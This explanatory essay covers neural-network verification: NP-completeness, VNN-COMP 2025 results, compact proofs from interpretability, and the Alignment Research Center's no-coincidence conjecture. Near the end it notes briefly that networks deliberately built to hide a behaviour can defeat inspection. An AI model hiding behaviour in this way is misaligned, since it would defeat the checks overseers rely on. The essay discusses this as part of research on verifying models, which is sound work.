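Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether any input violates a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which anyone can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right hint, which here is an input that violates the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question.

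Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows where the difficulty comes from. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks of this kind. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the hidden unit ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. The sum of such units counts the failed conditions. Two more units per variable can detect values between 0 and 1, so v variables and c conditions take c + 2v hidden units. Proving that at least one condition always fails means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

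For models that run without a limit, some questions have no general method for answering them. Musat's looped transformers can run any program, so a method that could always tell whether such a model will stop could also tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. A single pass through a network of fixed size doesn't have this problem, because at finite precision one could in principle try every input.

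Unless P equals NP, no method can quickly verify every network. But the theorem doesn't imply that hard networks are common, and its proof uses networks built by hand to encode puzzles. Even networks of this kind can be manageable. The competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and three programs solved them all within the time limits. Training might still produce networks that are hard to verify, but we have to test them to find out.

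### The refuted hypothesis about running time

NP-completeness doesn't determine how long the hard cases take, so theorists often derived running times by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The puzzle networks have one input per variable, so the hypothesis implied that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

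In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a new algorithm. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as 2^(n log log n/√log n), ignoring constants, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a computer-checked proof.

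Running-time bounds that relied on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, though some may still be true for other reasons. The NP-completeness of verification does not depend on it. P versus NP was still open in November, when Fortnow wrote about it again in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

The refutation makes no difference to verification in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just does an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which includes every puzzle that fits into a computer's memory. Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the usual method in practical puzzle solvers, including the competition's second-placed program. The algorithm doesn't help with NP problems in general either, because translating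 them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a large network's arithmetic would probably add too many as well.

### What verification programs can prove

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A program must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of about 2,700 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in 1,082. However, 1,080 of these questions were about two tiny networks that classify sentences. The table shows the winner's results on seven of the 25 sets of questions.

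| Networks | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
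| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about VGG-16 but only five-eighths of those about vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's signals nearly fixed. The transformer questions allowed every colour value to change by one step out of 255, and their designers had already removed the ones that simple methods could settle. So the table doesn't show that transformers are inherently harder to verify.

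Most of these properties are local, meaning they concern small changes to one particular input. Proofs that cover every input in a wide range are possible for very small networks. For example, one set of 12 questions was about whether a network that certifies the safety of a control system is right in every state the system can be in. The winner settled all 12, but the networks had at most about 4,000 weights and six inputs.

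The methods in this competition are far from being able to verify large language models. None of the 25 sets includes a network that writes text. Llama-3.1-405B has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. A ten-token passage from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^47 forms, and a language model also takes its own output as input.

Even a claimed proof can be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. When they allowed for errors of up to a millionth, five of the seven programs gave some answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave none. In the longer term, the organisers want to require programs to output proofs that others can check.

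### Better explanations give shorter proofs

General-purpose verification programs don't use an explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible lists.

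Gross and colleagues aimed to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Each proof first shows that a particular calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design, then records that calculation for one model's weights. The record makes up almost all of the proof's length, so they measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

By reverse-engineering one model, they found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. An increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 42 gets about 12 times as much as 40. They used this explanation to different degrees in different proofs:

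| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Use the structure of attention | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the explanation is correct. Explanations that covered more tended to give shorter proofs.

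The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If neither extra fives nor extra nines can make the model answer wrongly, no mixture of fives and nines can, so the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The computation it needs grows with the square of the list's length, whereas running the model on every list takes computation that grows exponentially.

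The third proof also treats attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true, since that component of attention is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the remaining components aren't exactly zero, and a proof must assume that whatever it leaves out does as much harm as possible. The guaranteed accuracy therefore falls to 70.2 per cent, although the model is as accurate as before. For proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee tended to be better in models that the explanation fitted more closely.

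Worst-case estimates overstate the error much more when many errors combine. For example, 1,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

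Padding doesn't affect a network's accuracy, and a unit with an outgoing weight of exactly zero adds almost nothing to a proof. But much of the padding in trained networks has small, nonzero effects, and a proof must bound all of them. A network can therefore be hard to prove anything about even when it computes a simple function by a method that people understand.

Later work supports the connection between explanations and proofs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* examines networks trained to combine mathematical operations, such as two ways of reordering five objects. This 2024 paper gives a new explanation of these networks, which led to shorter proofs with tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's signals as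 combinations of learned features. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by a factor of up to K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + error the layer adds

With K = 2 and an added error of 0.01 per layer, the bound is about 10 after ten layers. Part of the added error comes from neurons where several features interact, so the bound is tighter if neurons mostly handle one feature at a time.

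### The no-coincidence conjecture

Gross and colleagues suggest that one could assume typical errors instead of the worst possible ones, which would give up certainty. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has tried to state precisely when a convincing argument short of proof should exist. Its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if threes made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10 per cent, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

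The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice and whose running time is at most polynomial (bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), such that:

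- for every circuit C with property P, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

P has the same form as the properties in the competition, since it rules out certain outputs for a certain set of inputs. It is also extremely unlikely to hold by chance. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, the probability of having none is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as the one that flips every bit.

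If the figure were 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of this kind has a short proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that. Because 99 per cent allows for mistakes, the advice only has to give a good reason to believe that P holds. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. By the same kind of estimate, it has property P with a probability of about 37 per cent. V has to accept such circuits when they have P, and the only visible reason to accept them is that the first n bits don't change. V will therefore also accept similar circuits that don't have P.

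If something similar holds for neural networks, then any behavior that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network has a short, checkable reason in the structure of the network that shows it. This reason could be very hard to find, and people might not be able to read it. If the conjecture is false, the Alignment Research Center might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

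The case for the conjecture is mostly intuitive, and the center suspects that nobody could prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans toward the view that it is false. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which V wrongly accepts as small a share of circuits as one likes, though its running time may grow exponentially as that share shrinks. Refuting the conjecture would prove that P differs from NP, so a refutation is probably a long way off.

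### When random networks behave like random functions

Stating a similar conjecture for networks requires random networks in which a rare property would be a coincidence. Ordinary random circuits weren't suitable, because many deep ones give the same answer to every input. Random ReLU networks are also biased towards simple functions.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, study networks with random weights, inputs of a standard length, and a scale of weights that keeps signals at the same strength from layer to layer. They find that as depth grows, and width grows fast enough with it, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average output is zero for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The result relies on an approximation that ignores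 some small effects of limited width, and it excludes inputs that are multiples of one another.

Unlike tanh, plain ReLU doesn't meet the zero-average condition, because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting that average gives a shifted ReLU that does. If the signals for two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, their correlation after ten layers is about 0.90 with plain ReLU and about 0.05 with the shifted version. Most plain ReLU networks of this depth would therefore treat the two inputs alike, so that agreement wouldn't need a special explanation.

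Dunbar and Aaronson propose replacing reversible circuits with the networks that have nearly independent outputs. The rare property would be that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. The proposal applies only to random weights, and they see it as a first step. Networks deliberately built to hide a behaviour can defeat inspection, so results about ordinary training don't cover them.

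### Stating the property

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. This is easy to write for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, because one line of code gives the right answer. It is harder for the sentence classifiers in the competition, whose designers wanted each network to give the same answer however a person phrased a request. To make this exact, they generated variations of each sentence, turned every variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to prove is that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

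This only approximates what the designers wanted, because a rephrasing that nobody thought of may lie outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The winner found violations in 647 of the 1,080 boxes, but a violation doesn't prove that any real sentence would fool the classifier. The proofs also assume that the separate network used to turn sentences into numbers preserves their meaning.

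Pictures raise the same problem, since nobody has a formula for what a car looks like from 20 metres away. One set of questions is therefore about two joined networks, one that generates such pictures and one that uses them to estimate how far away the car is. The proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera records.

A proof that a language model never helps with a crime would require a definition of "help" precise enough to apply to every possible text. A second network that labels texts as harmful or harmless could provide one. But the proof would then show only that the model never produces text the second network labels harmful, and that network would mislabel some texts.
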